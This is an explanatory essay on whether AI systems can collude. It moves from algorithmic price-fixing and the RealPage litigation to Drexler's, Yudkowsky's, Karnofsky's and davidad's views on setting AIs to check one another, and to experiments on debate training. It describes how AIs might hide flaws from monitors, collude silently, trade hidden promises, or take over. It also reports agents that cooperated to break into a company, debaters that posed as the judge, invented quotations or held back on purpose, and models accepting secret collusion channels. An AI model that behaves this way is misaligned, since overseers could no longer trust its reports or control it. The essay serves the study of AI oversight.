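
### What could play the part of leniency for an AI

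A developer could give an agent full marks for its task if it reports a plot, or reward reporting during training. The agent has to want the reward and believe that it will get it. Firms can look at decades of cases in which authorities kept their word, but an agent whose run ends when it reports won't be there to receive a reward. Training on many examples in which reporting was rewarded might build the same trust.

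Silent coordination creates a further difficulty, because there may be nothing to confess. Two pricing agents that never exchanged a message have no incriminating emails to hand over, and may have no concept of being in a plot. Here it makes more sense to reward price cuts, which doesn't require proof that a cartel existed. Keppo and colleagues mention proposals for online marketplaces to do this by displaying cheaper sellers more prominently. A seller that cuts its price then wins more customers than it otherwise would, which raises D in the formula.

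Rewards for reporting also encourage fraud. If the reward outweighs the effort of staging a plot, two agents could stage one and have one of them report it. A developer can guard against this by comparing reports with its logs and by giving a smaller reward when the reporter started the plot.

### What the law can reach

US antitrust law punishes agreements between competitors. Firms that independently keep prices high by watching each other generally break no law, even if they use algorithms to do it. This rule made some sense when such tacit collusion was hard for people to sustain, but Calvano and colleagues warn that algorithms may be better at it. They add that regulators could now seize a pricing algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of the market, which was never possible with a human manager.

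The largest case so far concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In lawsuits that began in late 2022, renters accused RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators of using the software to collude. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements with the renters, according to a filing of October 15, 2026. The settlement fund is $359,925,000, according to Angeion Group's settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settling companies agreed to change their business practices but deny wrongdoing. No court ruled on who was right, so the case sets no precedent on whether shared pricing software is illegal.

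The federal government had sued RealPage separately and reached its own settlement, proposed in November 2025. The settlement bars the software from using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and any private data it trains on must be at least 12 months old. By the repeated-game condition, this should make collusion harder to sustain. With a weight of 0.95 per month and the profits in the example, a cartel collapses once price cuts go unnoticed for eight months. But landlords can still look up each other's advertised rents, so the real delay will be much shorter. A group of states is still pressing its own claims. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* describes their reply to RealPage's argument that the federal deal had made those claims moot.

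RealPage is also an easier case than two independent algorithms, because the landlords all gave their data to one company. Two new state laws also focus on shared algorithms. One of them, California's AB 325, took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data, as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing anyone into adopting the prices such an algorithm recommends, and it makes it easier for a lawsuit to reach the stage where defendants must hand over evidence.

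New York's law took effect on December 15, 2025 and applies only to rental housing. It targets software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends rents to them. A landlord can violate it recklessly or intentionally. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it violated free speech.

Neither law clearly covers the sellers in the experiments. Two shops that asked the same language model for prices might count as sharing an algorithm under AB 325, but someone would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion. Two shops with separate systems that learned to avoid price wars would probably not be liable. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) argues that regulators may have to examine agents' instructions, reasoning and responses to past prices, as well as their code and the prices they charge. A ban on certain phrases in instructions would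 be hard to write because the wording that raised GPT-4's prices was so innocent.

### Why power is harder to coordinate than prices

Pricing experiments show that AI systems can coordinate even when they have separate owners, opposed interests and a ban on messages. The algorithms needed no plan or shared goal, only repeated interactions in which each could see what the other had done. Agents inside a company could meet those conditions too, for example if two of them regularly check each other's work and each learns that the other returns leniency.

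But a price is a single number that everyone can see and adjust thousands of times. Breaking into a company, by contrast, takes many different jobs done in the right order, and the agents in the July incident needed tens of thousands of messages to do it. Silent coordination seems better suited to inaction, such as not reporting a problem, than to an active attack. The threat of punishment also works only if there is a next round. An agent that expects one decisive success has little to fear from allies it betrays, which should make such a coalition harder to hold together.

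That assumes the colluding agents are competitors. In a market, undercutting raises profit at first, so D is larger than C. Agents that all want the same outcome gain nothing by defecting. If D is smaller than C, the threshold in the formula is below zero, and the arrangement holds even among agents that don't care about the future. The July agents were close to this case.

Developers have more power over their agents than competition authorities have over firms. They can change an agent's rewards, limit what it sees, copy it for a test or shut it down. They also want the collusion to stop, whereas a company with a profitable pricing agent may prefer not to know about it. But developers have to be more careful about which kind of betrayal they encourage. A seller that stops colluding lowers prices whatever its motives, while an agent that betrays its allies might report them or might take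 for itself the access they had meant to share.

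## Drexler's proposal to rely on many differing AI systems

A developer can lower the risk that a defecting agent seizes power by giving it access to very little. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes using AI systems that only answer questions. Drexler would put a hard question to many different systems, have some of them look for faults in the others' answers, and keep them from agreeing on a lie.

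### Honest answers from untrusted systems

Drexler's proposal concerns AI systems that answer questions far better than people can, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called oracles. People would like to ask oracles for help with AI safety, but an oracle might have developed its own goals in training and give false answers that serve them. A second oracle could check the first one's answers unless the two colluded, and many researchers have assumed that they would.

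Drexler argues that a group of systems can be trustworthy even if none of its members is. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025), he recalls that around 1990 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish the idea.

Strange Cities' *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* describes a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as one cornerstone of Drexler's thinking. He treats intelligence as a property, like skill at prediction, that a system can have without having interests. His example is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. His case against collusion doesn't depend on this view, because he treats the oracles, for the sake of argument, as actors that might want to deceive people together, and asks what would stop them.

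The 2025 essay extends the proposal from answering questions to running large projects. Competing models propose and criticise plans. People choose a plan, with advice from other systems that compete to point out problems. Specialised agents carry out the steps within a budget and a schedule, and separate systems monitor the work and report to people. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, describes Drexler's recent work as a move from singular systems towards an ecology.

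### Six conditions that make collusion hard

Drexler's first condition is that there are many systems, because a plot then needs more participants and any of them might refuse. This helps only if his second condition also holds, that the plot fails unless everyone joins. For example, if twenty AI critics examine a plan and any one of them can show people a flaw, the other nineteen can't hide it by keeping quiet.

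The third condition is diversity. The systems should have different training histories, abilities and objectives, so that one is rewarded for proposing a plan and another for finding its flaws. They are then less likely to pursue the same goal or find the same chance to cheat.

Drexler's 2019 list did not include constrained communication, which he added later. Information should flow only through a few channels chosen by the designers, so a critic might receive a plan and nothing else. Two oracles that can't exchange messages can't agree on a lie beforehand, although they could still independently tell the same one. Drexler also points out that the systems don't need a shared clock, and without one they would struggle to coordinate the timing of their actions. Developers already have a reason to withhold the clock, since doing so makes results easier to reproduce.

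The fifth condition is that each system makes one-off decisions and sees little of what the others do. The pricing algorithms kept prices high because each could see the other's last price and respond to it. An oracle with no memory of earlier questions can't reward another system for having cooperated or punish it for having defected.

Finally, the systems should lack shared knowledge of their situation. An oracle that doesn't know how many critics will read its answer, or what they will look for, can't work out its chance of getting away with a lie.

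Drexler thought developers would meet most of these conditions anyway, for ordinary engineering reasons. Several proposals are usually better than one, independent critics catch honest mistakes, and a model that doesn't change gives stable results. The agents in the July incident met nearly all the conditions that Drexler said make collusion easy, including similar members, free communication and repeated decisions that others could see, so the incident doesn't test his proposal. But it suggests that developers won't adopt his conditions just because they are convenient, since persistent and cooperative agents are convenient too.

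It also suggests that the conditions are hard to maintain, since OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, expects that as AI systems become more capable, agents will increasingly create their own means of communication. Keeping agents memoryless is also hard. An agent that remembers nothing can still read a note that an earlier agent left in a shared folder, so the developer has to wipe the agents' surroundings as well.

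### Twenty systems and one defector

Suppose a plot needs all 20 systems in a group, and each has a 10% chance of defecting from it. If they decide independently, the plot survives with probability 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12%. If all 20 always choose alike, it survives with probability 90%, the same as with a single system.

Real groups probably fall in between. If the 20 systems are four copies each of five models, and copies of a model always make the same choice, the plot survives with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. With ten copies each of two models, the figure is 81%. Each additional independent model multiplies the probability by 0.9, while extra copies of a model already in the group have no effect. Getting the probability below 1% would take 44 independent models in all.

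Drexler accepts that for some purposes people must count several copies of a model as a single source of information. In a later article on language models, he also argues that people can build strong problem-solvers from systems in diverse roles, and that language models can readily play those roles. Giving one model several roles would be much cheaper than training 20 models. But the model would have the same weights whether it was told to propose or to criticise, so any hidden aim from training would probably be present in both roles.

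Drexler thinks some safeguards would work even on copies of the same system. Limited communication channels stop copies from coordinating on anything that requires new information. An auditor can also restart a copy from a saved point many times, changing the question slightly each time, to check whether its answers are consistent. A system that can't tell how often an auditor will test it this way has a reason not to lie.

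The result depends even more on each system's chance of defecting. If that chance is 1% instead of 10%, a plot among 20 fully independent systems has an 82% chance of surviving, slightly higher than a plot between two independent systems at 10%. Researchers who expect collusion mostly think that greater capability would lower the chance of defecting.

Larger groups can also make collusion more likely if a plot needs only a few members. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being willing to join, and three are enough. The chance of finding at least three willing systems is 32% among 20 independent systems and 99.8% among 100. Authoritarian rulers keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough support for a coup. So Drexler's first condition works well for critics, who must all stay silent for a lie to pass, but it is bad advice for agents that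 each have dangerous access.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known opponent of this approach. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) imagines a world with humanity and twenty superintelligences that all have different goals. He thinks the natural outcome is that the twenty cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. The blog Bayesian Investor summarizes the worry as AIs cooperating well enough to function as a single AI.

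Later that year Drexler published an expanded version of his argument. Yudkowsky replied to him that if twenty entities much smarter than you can all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, it is hubris to think you can set things up so that they won't cooperate. They may find a strategy you didn't think of. He sketched one in which each AI simulates the range of AIs it might be dealing with and cooperates if it expects enough cooperation in return.

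In his view, people can't join such a bargain because they can't predict an AI's reasoning well enough to know whether it would keep its side. If they could, they wouldn't need an elaborate arrangement of rival AIs, because they could negotiate with one AI or build one they knew would cooperate.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* explains how AIs might collude without exchanging messages. Some ways of reasoning are better than others, so very capable AIs would arrive at them independently. Each would realise that the others had done the same, and could predict their choices from its own conclusions. If so, it would not matter that the systems had different origins or could not communicate, because they would choose as if they were copies of one system.

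This seems too strong. Two excellent chess players may choose the same move in the same position, but a critic that has seen one page of a plan knows less about it than the system that wrote it. To predict another AI's choice, an AI has to know the other's goals, what it has been told, and how it reasons. Drexler's conditions vary the systems' goals and restrict what they are told. How much protection this gives depends on how much a very capable system could infer from very little information.

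Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the plan in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the website for their book about the danger of superintelligence. They compare it to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. At first the sociopaths fight among themselves, and the children benefit. The children also have a chest of treasure, which they use to reward anyone who informs on a plot. This works until the sociopaths can take the chest.

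Yudkowsky and Soares add that the AIs' incentive to collude grows as the work nears completion. If people use untrusted AIs to learn how to build a trustworthy superintelligence, success would end those AIs' chances of ever controlling anything. In the analogy, the sociopaths are helping with a ritual that will make the children rulers forever, and they will search hardest for a way to collude just before it is finished. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a monitor has to be smart enough to see through the other AIs' tricks, yet people can ignore the risk that it will betray them only if it is fairly dumb.

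The analogy assumes some of what it is meant to show, because everyone in the city is a sociopath and free to talk to the others, whereas Drexler's proposal would put them in separate rooms. The point about the chest still holds. A reward for reporting works only while people control the reward and the AIs believe that people will keep controlling it.

### Who has to prove what

Drexler's answer is partly about the burden of proof. He claims only that some arrangements of AI systems would resist collusion, so describing one that would fail doesn't refute him. To dismiss the whole approach, a critic would have to argue that every arrangement fails. In 2019 Drexler quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had written that the case for robust collusion rests on many implicit assumptions that nobody had yet spelled out. Three years later Drexler still hadn't seen anyone do so.

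The logic is sound, but developers have to choose one arrangement and rely on it, and knowing that a good one exists doesn't tell them whether theirs is good. Yudkowsky granted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences contains a defector, but he doubted that current training methods could produce such a set or that the defection would benefit people.

Drexler also responds to the worry that very capable oracles would guess each other's existence and collude without communicating. He writes that if they can infer that much, they can also infer that there are systems unlike themselves, including judges and competitors, and would see that a shared lie is risky. This is persuasive if the judges are independent, but if they would join the plot, a system clever enough to infer their existence might infer that too.

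The two men agree more about weaker systems. Yudkowsky could believe that people might keep relatively weak AIs from cooperating, but he asked how anyone would use them to stop stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. Drexler would use them for engineering, planning and simulated attacks, to build strong defences before a dangerous system appears. The defenders would move first and could gather far more physical resources than an attacker. In the 2025 essay, Drexler adds that such defences would be needed even if someone learned to build a perfectly well-behaved superintelligence, because careless or malicious people could still build a dangerous one.

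Their disagreement is therefore partly about how much time the world has to prepare. Systems that don't collude this year could be very useful if the world has several years, and much less useful if it has six months.

Yudkowsky also objected that even weak AIs get a lot of practice in thinking about minds and deception if their job is to detect each other's lies. He would rather have a single AI that works on one narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds, although he expects that plan to fail too. His objection is a good reason to be careful with AI lie detectors, but it matters less for an AI critic that checks a bridge design for weak joints.

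### Whether every AI gains from removing human control

AIs with different aims can still have a common interest in ending human control. Suppose two AIs expect people to shut them both down unless they join forces. If they win, a coin toss decides which one takes over. Each values its own victory at 1 and values both a shutdown and the other's victory at 0. Joining is therefore worth 0.5 to each, and refusing is worth 0. Twenty such AIs would each have a one-in-twenty chance of taking over, so joining would still be worth 0.05 to each.

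Joining stops being worthwhile only if each AI dislikes the other's victory as much as it wants its own. The other's victory is then worth −1, so the coin toss is worth 0, the same as a shutdown. This requires the two AIs' aims to be almost exactly opposed, and Yudkowsky thinks producing such a pair would take far more control over AIs' aims than current training provides.

People fare better in this calculation if the AIs have something to lose. If permitted work is worth 0.1 to each AI, the pair would still revolt for 0.5, but the twenty would not revolt for 0.05. The twenty might still revolt if they could agree to share the gains, because an AI whose satisfaction grows slowly with its share might be satisfied with a twentieth of everything.

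Some AIs might also side with people. If an AI's goals differ from those of both people and the other AIs, allying with people could be as useful to it as allying against them. An AI that was partly aligned with people would have a further reason to side with them.

European colonial history suggests that such alliances are possible but not very safe. In *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, one critic points out that the colonial powers competed and fought with each other, and that local peoples took sides. The reply was to ask how often the colonised ended up better off. Even when stronger parties are real rivals, weaker ones may lose whichever side wins.

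### Karnofsky's checks and balances

Holden Karnofsky is more hopeful than Yudkowsky but less confident than Drexler. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022), he imagines an AI company about to build very powerful systems. He thinks a central part of its safety plan should be using AIs with different abilities and incentives to check each other.

His clearest example concerns security flaws. An AI with its own aims might find a flaw and hide it until it had found enough others to be useful. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* suggests training some AIs only to find and fix flaws, so that revealing one is rewarded more than almost anything else they could do. If several of these AIs compete, and each must find flaws the others missed to score well, none can count on the rest to leave a flaw hidden, and one that keeps a flaw secret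 may lose the credit for finding it.

An AI watchdog also has an advantage over human auditors because it may think like the system it watches, and so notice opportunities for deception that people can't see. Since similarity makes collusion easier, Karnofsky would vary the watchdogs. He would penalise some heavily for false alarms and others for missing a problem. Only some could examine another AI's internal state, and some would lack random facts that the rest knew.

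Drexler doesn't think a system of many differing AIs has to work perfectly. Colluding AIs would probably still have to reveal some real security flaws to look useful, even if they hid the most important ones. A small increase in the chance of getting caught could also make deception much less worthwhile.

But he considers it a major open question whether collusion would defeat the scheme. It might also work for a long time and then fail. Each generation of AIs helps to train a slightly more capable one, so the balance has to hold every time, and a single period in which the AIs corrupt their training could ruin the scheme. *Response to Holden's alignment plan* compares his proposal to the checks and balances in human institutions, which have a poor record of dealing with threats to humanity's survival.

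### Promises that AIs might not keep

A critic that hides a plot gives up a reward now in the hope of a larger one later. Karnofsky describes a case where one AI proposes a plan that would quietly take power away from people. A critic notices the danger but realizes that the AIs in charge afterwards could compensate it for staying silent, perhaps by rebuilding it and giving it the reward it missed. Less capable critics may not think of this, so the planner has to hope that they don't notice the danger either.

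The critic does better by staying silent only if the winners are likely enough to keep their promise. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for reporting the plan, or 10 later if it stays silent, the plan succeeds and the winners keep their word. If the plan has a 40% chance of success, the expected reward for silence is 4 times the probability that they keep it. The critic should therefore stay silent if it puts that probability above 25%. If the reward for reporting is 3, the threshold rises to 75%. If the chance of success is only 12%, as in the example of twenty independent systems, the expected reward for silence is at most 1.2, so the threshold is about 83% even when the reward for reporting is 1.

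The winners would have no obvious reason to reward the critic, since by then they would no longer need it. Karnofsky suggests several ways around this. AIs that wanted power for AIs in general would count any AI's victory as their own, so they would need no reward. Others might exchange hidden promises and believe them because they could inspect each other's internal workings. An AI might also suspect that other AIs are running it in a simulation to test whether it cooperates, though Karnofsky is unsure how likely this is.

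A developer can interfere with the first two. It can try to find out whether its models want power for themselves or for AIs generally, and it can prevent most of them from inspecting the others' internals.

Karnofsky also proposes a way to test how much an AI trusts that it will be rewarded later. The company puts the AI in a virtual environment that it could take over but is too weak to escape. The company promises to spend $10 million running the environment whatever the AI does, and not to punish a takeover. An AI that wants power would have to give up $10 million worth of computing to keep that secret, for the sake of a reward from some distant successor. People would learn something important from a takeover, but less if the AI didn't attempt one, because it may just not have believed the offer.

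### Whether people can judge a warning

Defection helps only if people recognise it. Cold Takes compares the problem to that of an eight-year-old who has asked one adult to check whether another is lying. When the first adult says the second is lying and the second denies it, the child has to decide whom to believe.

Letting any member of a group stop a plan makes this harder, because honest mistakes also add up. Suppose each of 20 independent critics wrongly objects to 5% of harmless plans. Then 64% of harmless plans will draw at least one objection. If plots are rare, nearly all the objections will be false, like the monitor's alarms in the earlier example, and people will have to examine the reasons behind them.

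If a critic claims that a certain input makes another model misbehave, people can check by trying the input. A claim that a research strategy will cause trouble in ten years is much harder to test, and a clever AI might argue well for either side. Karnofsky suggests relying more on critics that seldom raise false alarms and becoming more cautious as the number of objections grows. He adds that if people are overwhelmed by disputes between AIs that they can't settle, this is itself good evidence that something is wrong.

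Colluding AIs could exploit the same weakness by burying one honest warning under dozens of plausible false ones, so they wouldn't have to persuade every critic to keep quiet. Drexler's second condition, that a single defector is enough to stop a plot, therefore depends on people as well as on how the systems are arranged.

### Davidad's case for large groups and narrow answers

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, takes a position between Drexler and Yudkowsky. Until recently he directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British research programme. He agrees with Drexler that collusion can be made very unlikely, but thinks this takes careful design and a large group of AIs. He sides with Yudkowsky on two AIs in an open-ended contest, and expects the chance of collusion to approach certainty as they become more capable. With only two players, each can identify the one it has to reach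 an agreement with, and there is no other player to expose them.

Drexler would also restrict what the AIs' answers can do. Some search programs use an AI's hints only to decide where to look first. A program planning delivery routes, for example, can rule out whole groups of routes by calculation and prove that the one it returns is the shortest. A bad hint slows the search but can't make the program return a longer route. AIs that supply such hints have little opportunity to deceive people or signal to each other.

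The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast interview with davidad, describes a stricter version. People would specify a problem so tightly, with perhaps fifty tiebreakers, that only one answer is correct, so an isolated AI couldn't hide a message in its choice between equally good answers. He estimates that such tasks could eventually account for 5–12% of GDP, which is a lot of useful work but leaves most of the economy to systems whose answers people can't specify so exactly.

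By the time of that interview, he had put much of his hope in a different kind of group. He expects dangerous AIs to appear, but also many good ones that could form a coalition to defend against them. The coalition would have between 5 and 31 centres of power, few enough to agree on changes to their rules. They would run on different model weights, so that one company's bad training decision couldn't corrupt a majority of them.

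Using different weights can lower the chance that most centres turn bad. If each of five centres independently has a 10% chance of turning bad, the chance that at least three do is 0.9%. If three of the five run on the same model and turn bad together, that chance rises to 10%, the same as for a single centre.

Davidad's coalition depends on AIs trusting each other, which Drexler tries to prevent. Its members would use mathematical proofs to show one another that they are reliable, and dangerous AIs might use the same tools to make their own promises credible. Davidad expects the good side to benefit more, because he thinks good AIs are all good in the same way, while rogue AIs go wrong in different ways. But AIs can also share an ordinary goal, as in the July incident, when hundreds of agents cooperated because they were all trying to pass a test.

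## Debate and other training that sets AIs against each other

The agents in the July incident could help each other freely because one agent's pass didn't hurt the others. A developer can remove that common interest by training two AIs on a game that only one of them can win. The best-known such game is debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way for people to train AIs whose work they can't check themselves.

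### How a round works

Both AIs receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. The winner gains as much reward as the loser loses.

In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, two debaters answer the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing to say that would change the judge's mind. The debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same.

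An example with invented numbers shows why neither AI benefits from a joint lie. Suppose both AIs know the true answer but could back the same lie instead. If they give the same answer, true or false, the judge picks a winner at random. If only one lies, the other exposes the lie and wins 80% of the time. The table gives each AI's chance of winning, with Alice's first.

| | Bob lies | Bob tells the truth |
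|---|---|---|
| Alice lies | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Alice tells the truth | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Alice does better by telling the truth whatever Bob does, and the same is true of Bob. If both lie, each wins half the time, the same as if both were honest, but either could raise its chance of winning to 80% by exposing the other.

The two AIs' payoffs in each cell add up to 1, so no deal can make both AIs better off. Unlike sellers that agree to keep prices high, debaters have no extra gain to share. They could agree to take turns winning, but each would still win only half the time.

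All this assumes a reasonably good judge. If the AI that exposed a lie won only 40% of the time, lying would be the better choice for both. Irving and colleagues therefore base the proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say only experiments can show whether this holds for a given kind of question.

### Settling a long argument in a few steps

A debate can be short even if the full argument is enormous, because the AIs only have to pursue one point of disagreement. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a billion, which the judge cannot count. She also has to give a figure for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those figures is wrong, and Bob says which. They split that half the same way and continue. After about 30 splits only one number is left, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

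If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations could in theory use debate to get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues tested a very simple version of debate using pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each picture. Given six random pixels, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the pictures. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. In these games, the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the game, the honest player's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%, which is a good reason to make debaters commit to an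 answer at the start.

### Judges who had not read the story

By 2024 language models were good enough to debate in words. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had them debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Each question had two possible answers, and each debater defended one over three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. Software marked which of their quotations came from the story.

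The experimenters compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single model arguing for an answer that is wrong half the time.

| Judge | Accuracy without help | With a consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and using the most convincing one. Greater persuasiveness made the model judges more accurate when they heard debaters but less accurate when they heard consultants.

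The judges in this experiment lacked only information, and the software guaranteed that the quotations were real. Khan and colleagues note that without that guarantee, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right.

Debate helps less when the judge lacks skill rather than information. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other questions it helped slightly or not at all, and the weakest judge did better alone.

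Results were more encouraging when a model could choose which answer to defend, as it would in real use. Arguing alone as a consultant, the model convinced judges about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, judges were much better at noticing that it was wrong, though somewhat worse at accepting its answer when it was right.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued most persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs, which adds some support for the idea that lying is harder. These studies don't establish that debate makes AIs honest, because most of the models had earlier training that encouraged honesty, and neither of the 2024 studies trained its main debaters on the judge's verdicts.

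### Flaws that neither side can find

The debate about prime numbers works because Bob can tell which half of the range Alice has miscounted. But she could make a 100-step argument with one false step that neither of them could find in any reasonable time. Bob may know that her conclusion is wrong, but he can't refute her without locating the mistake. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

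In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), Alice, the prover, still breaks the argument into steps, but Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each step is true. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is inaccurate. If Bob gives each of the 100 steps a 99% chance, she can't beat him, because she doesn't know which step is flawed either.

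This requires that small errors in Bob's probabilities don't change the conclusion. For questions where they would, the procedure gives no answer, which is safe but not useful. The procedure also doesn't penalise Alice for using a word in different senses in different steps.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI that does research in an offline data centre, which the developer resets after each run of perhaps 12 hours. Before relying on debate training, the developer would have to show that it had made the AI good at debate, that being good at debate meant being mostly honest, that continued training would keep the AI honest in use, and that its remaining errors couldn't add up to a disaster. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

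One major gap is that a debater might deliberately avoid certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. If both debaters did it, a lie could survive even though each would score higher by exposing it.

### A critic that slowed down cheating

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early test of training on debates, and its title gives the main result. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model to play both Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If Alice won six of the eight votes, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

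When Alice was trained without Bob for comparison, she learned to fool the judge, and her reward rose while her accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included text posing as the judge or as Bob.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him, and with Bob it held up much longer as training continued. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Avoiding a collapse matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

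### Opposed rewards and shared aims

Developers choose a model's rewards but can't directly choose what it ends up wanting. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that an earlier mathematical model of debate let the designer choose the debaters' preferences. Real debaters are often two copies of one AI model, and the copies would probably share any aim besides winning.

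Suppose that if both AIs back a lie, people will adopt a plan that both AIs want, and that the plan is worth G to each, on a scale where winning a debate is worth 1. Lying together is then worth 0.5 + G to each, and exposing the other is still worth 0.8. If G is more than 0.3, neither has a reason to expose the lie. Telling the truth together is also stable, because an AI that lied alone would win only 20% of the time. The lie therefore works only if each AI expects the other to go along with it, and copies of one model may expect this without communicating.

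Irving and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which Alice hacks the software that runs the debate so that both AIs win forever. They reply that Bob could win by reporting her. But if Bob believed the hack would succeed, he would have little reason to report her for the sake of one ordinary win.

Still, training could break such a pact. If Bob exposed one lie in a hundred, 10,000 lies would give about 100 successes for training to reinforce, and he would probably learn to expose lies more often. If he exposed only one in a million, there would probably be no successes to reinforce. To keep the pact, the AIs would have to almost never expose each other's lies, starting early in training.

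To test for this, Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing Alice and training Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. But the test depends on Bob trying his best, which he might not do if he was part of the pact.

Nobody seems to have trained two models as debate opponents and then offered them something both could gain by colluding. In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested whether training could override bad instructions. They told Alice to give wrong answers, and in some runs with a weaker judge they also told Bob to mislead it. Training still raised Alice's accuracy to about its usual peak. This is encouraging, but an instruction is probably easier to override than an aim learned in training, and Alice and Bob had nothing to gain from obeying.

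Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered rival agents a joint gain in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. In one experiment, four agents played a bluffing card game, and an agent could accept a secret channel to a partner of its choice. Although the offer described the channel as unfair to the other players, ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. When the offer was worded neutrally, Claude accepted every time and Qwen 58% of the time. These models had instructions to compete but no training as opponents, so the result may be weak evidence about trained debaters.

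The card game also shows why the number of players matters. When two players split a fixed total, one can gain only what the other loses, but among four players, two can gain together while the others lose. A developer that let several AIs compete for one prize would therefore lose the guarantee, which ordinary debate provides, that two AIs cannot both gain by colluding.

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing training against a joint gain. Two agents each did a task and then checked the other's work, ten times in a row. The rules let an agent approve work only after reading the complete log of how its partner had done it. The logs were too long to send, so the agents should have rejected everything. But the game rewarded both agents when a verdict matched the truth, and about 87% of the work was correct, so following the rule usually lost them points. They drifted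 into approving work without seeing the log, and both did so in 65% of the episodes.

Luo and colleagues then trained the model with a different reward, based on whether an agent had the evidence for its verdict. Collusion fell to 1% of episodes, although the game still rewarded it. A trained agent also kept refusing when paired with an untrained agent that approved without evidence. So training can produce a checker that resists a joint gain, at least on the kind of task it has practised. It is less clear that this would work if the agents had goals beyond scoring points in a game.

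### Lazy checkers and false accusers

A developer can also train one model to find another's faults without a full debate, as in Karnofsky's proposal for AIs that compete to find security flaws. The reward then has to discourage the fault-finding model from approving everything or objecting to everything.

Fining a checker for approving bad work is harder than it sounds. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, rejecting good work costs 1, and approving bad work costs 1 + λ, where λ is an extra fine. If work is good with probability p, Luo and colleagues show that approving it unread pays unless

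λ ≥ (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The fine has to be about 11 points at p = 0.87 and 196 at p = 0.99. The better the agents become at their work, the more tempting it is to approve that work unchecked. The PROVE reward avoids this by deducting a point for any approval without evidence, even if the work is good.

False accusations are the opposite problem. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Bob received only what Alice lost, so he had nothing to gain by admitting that she was right. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions anyway. He often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. He had also learned to quibble over ambiguous wording in the problems. With a weaker judge, he made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question.

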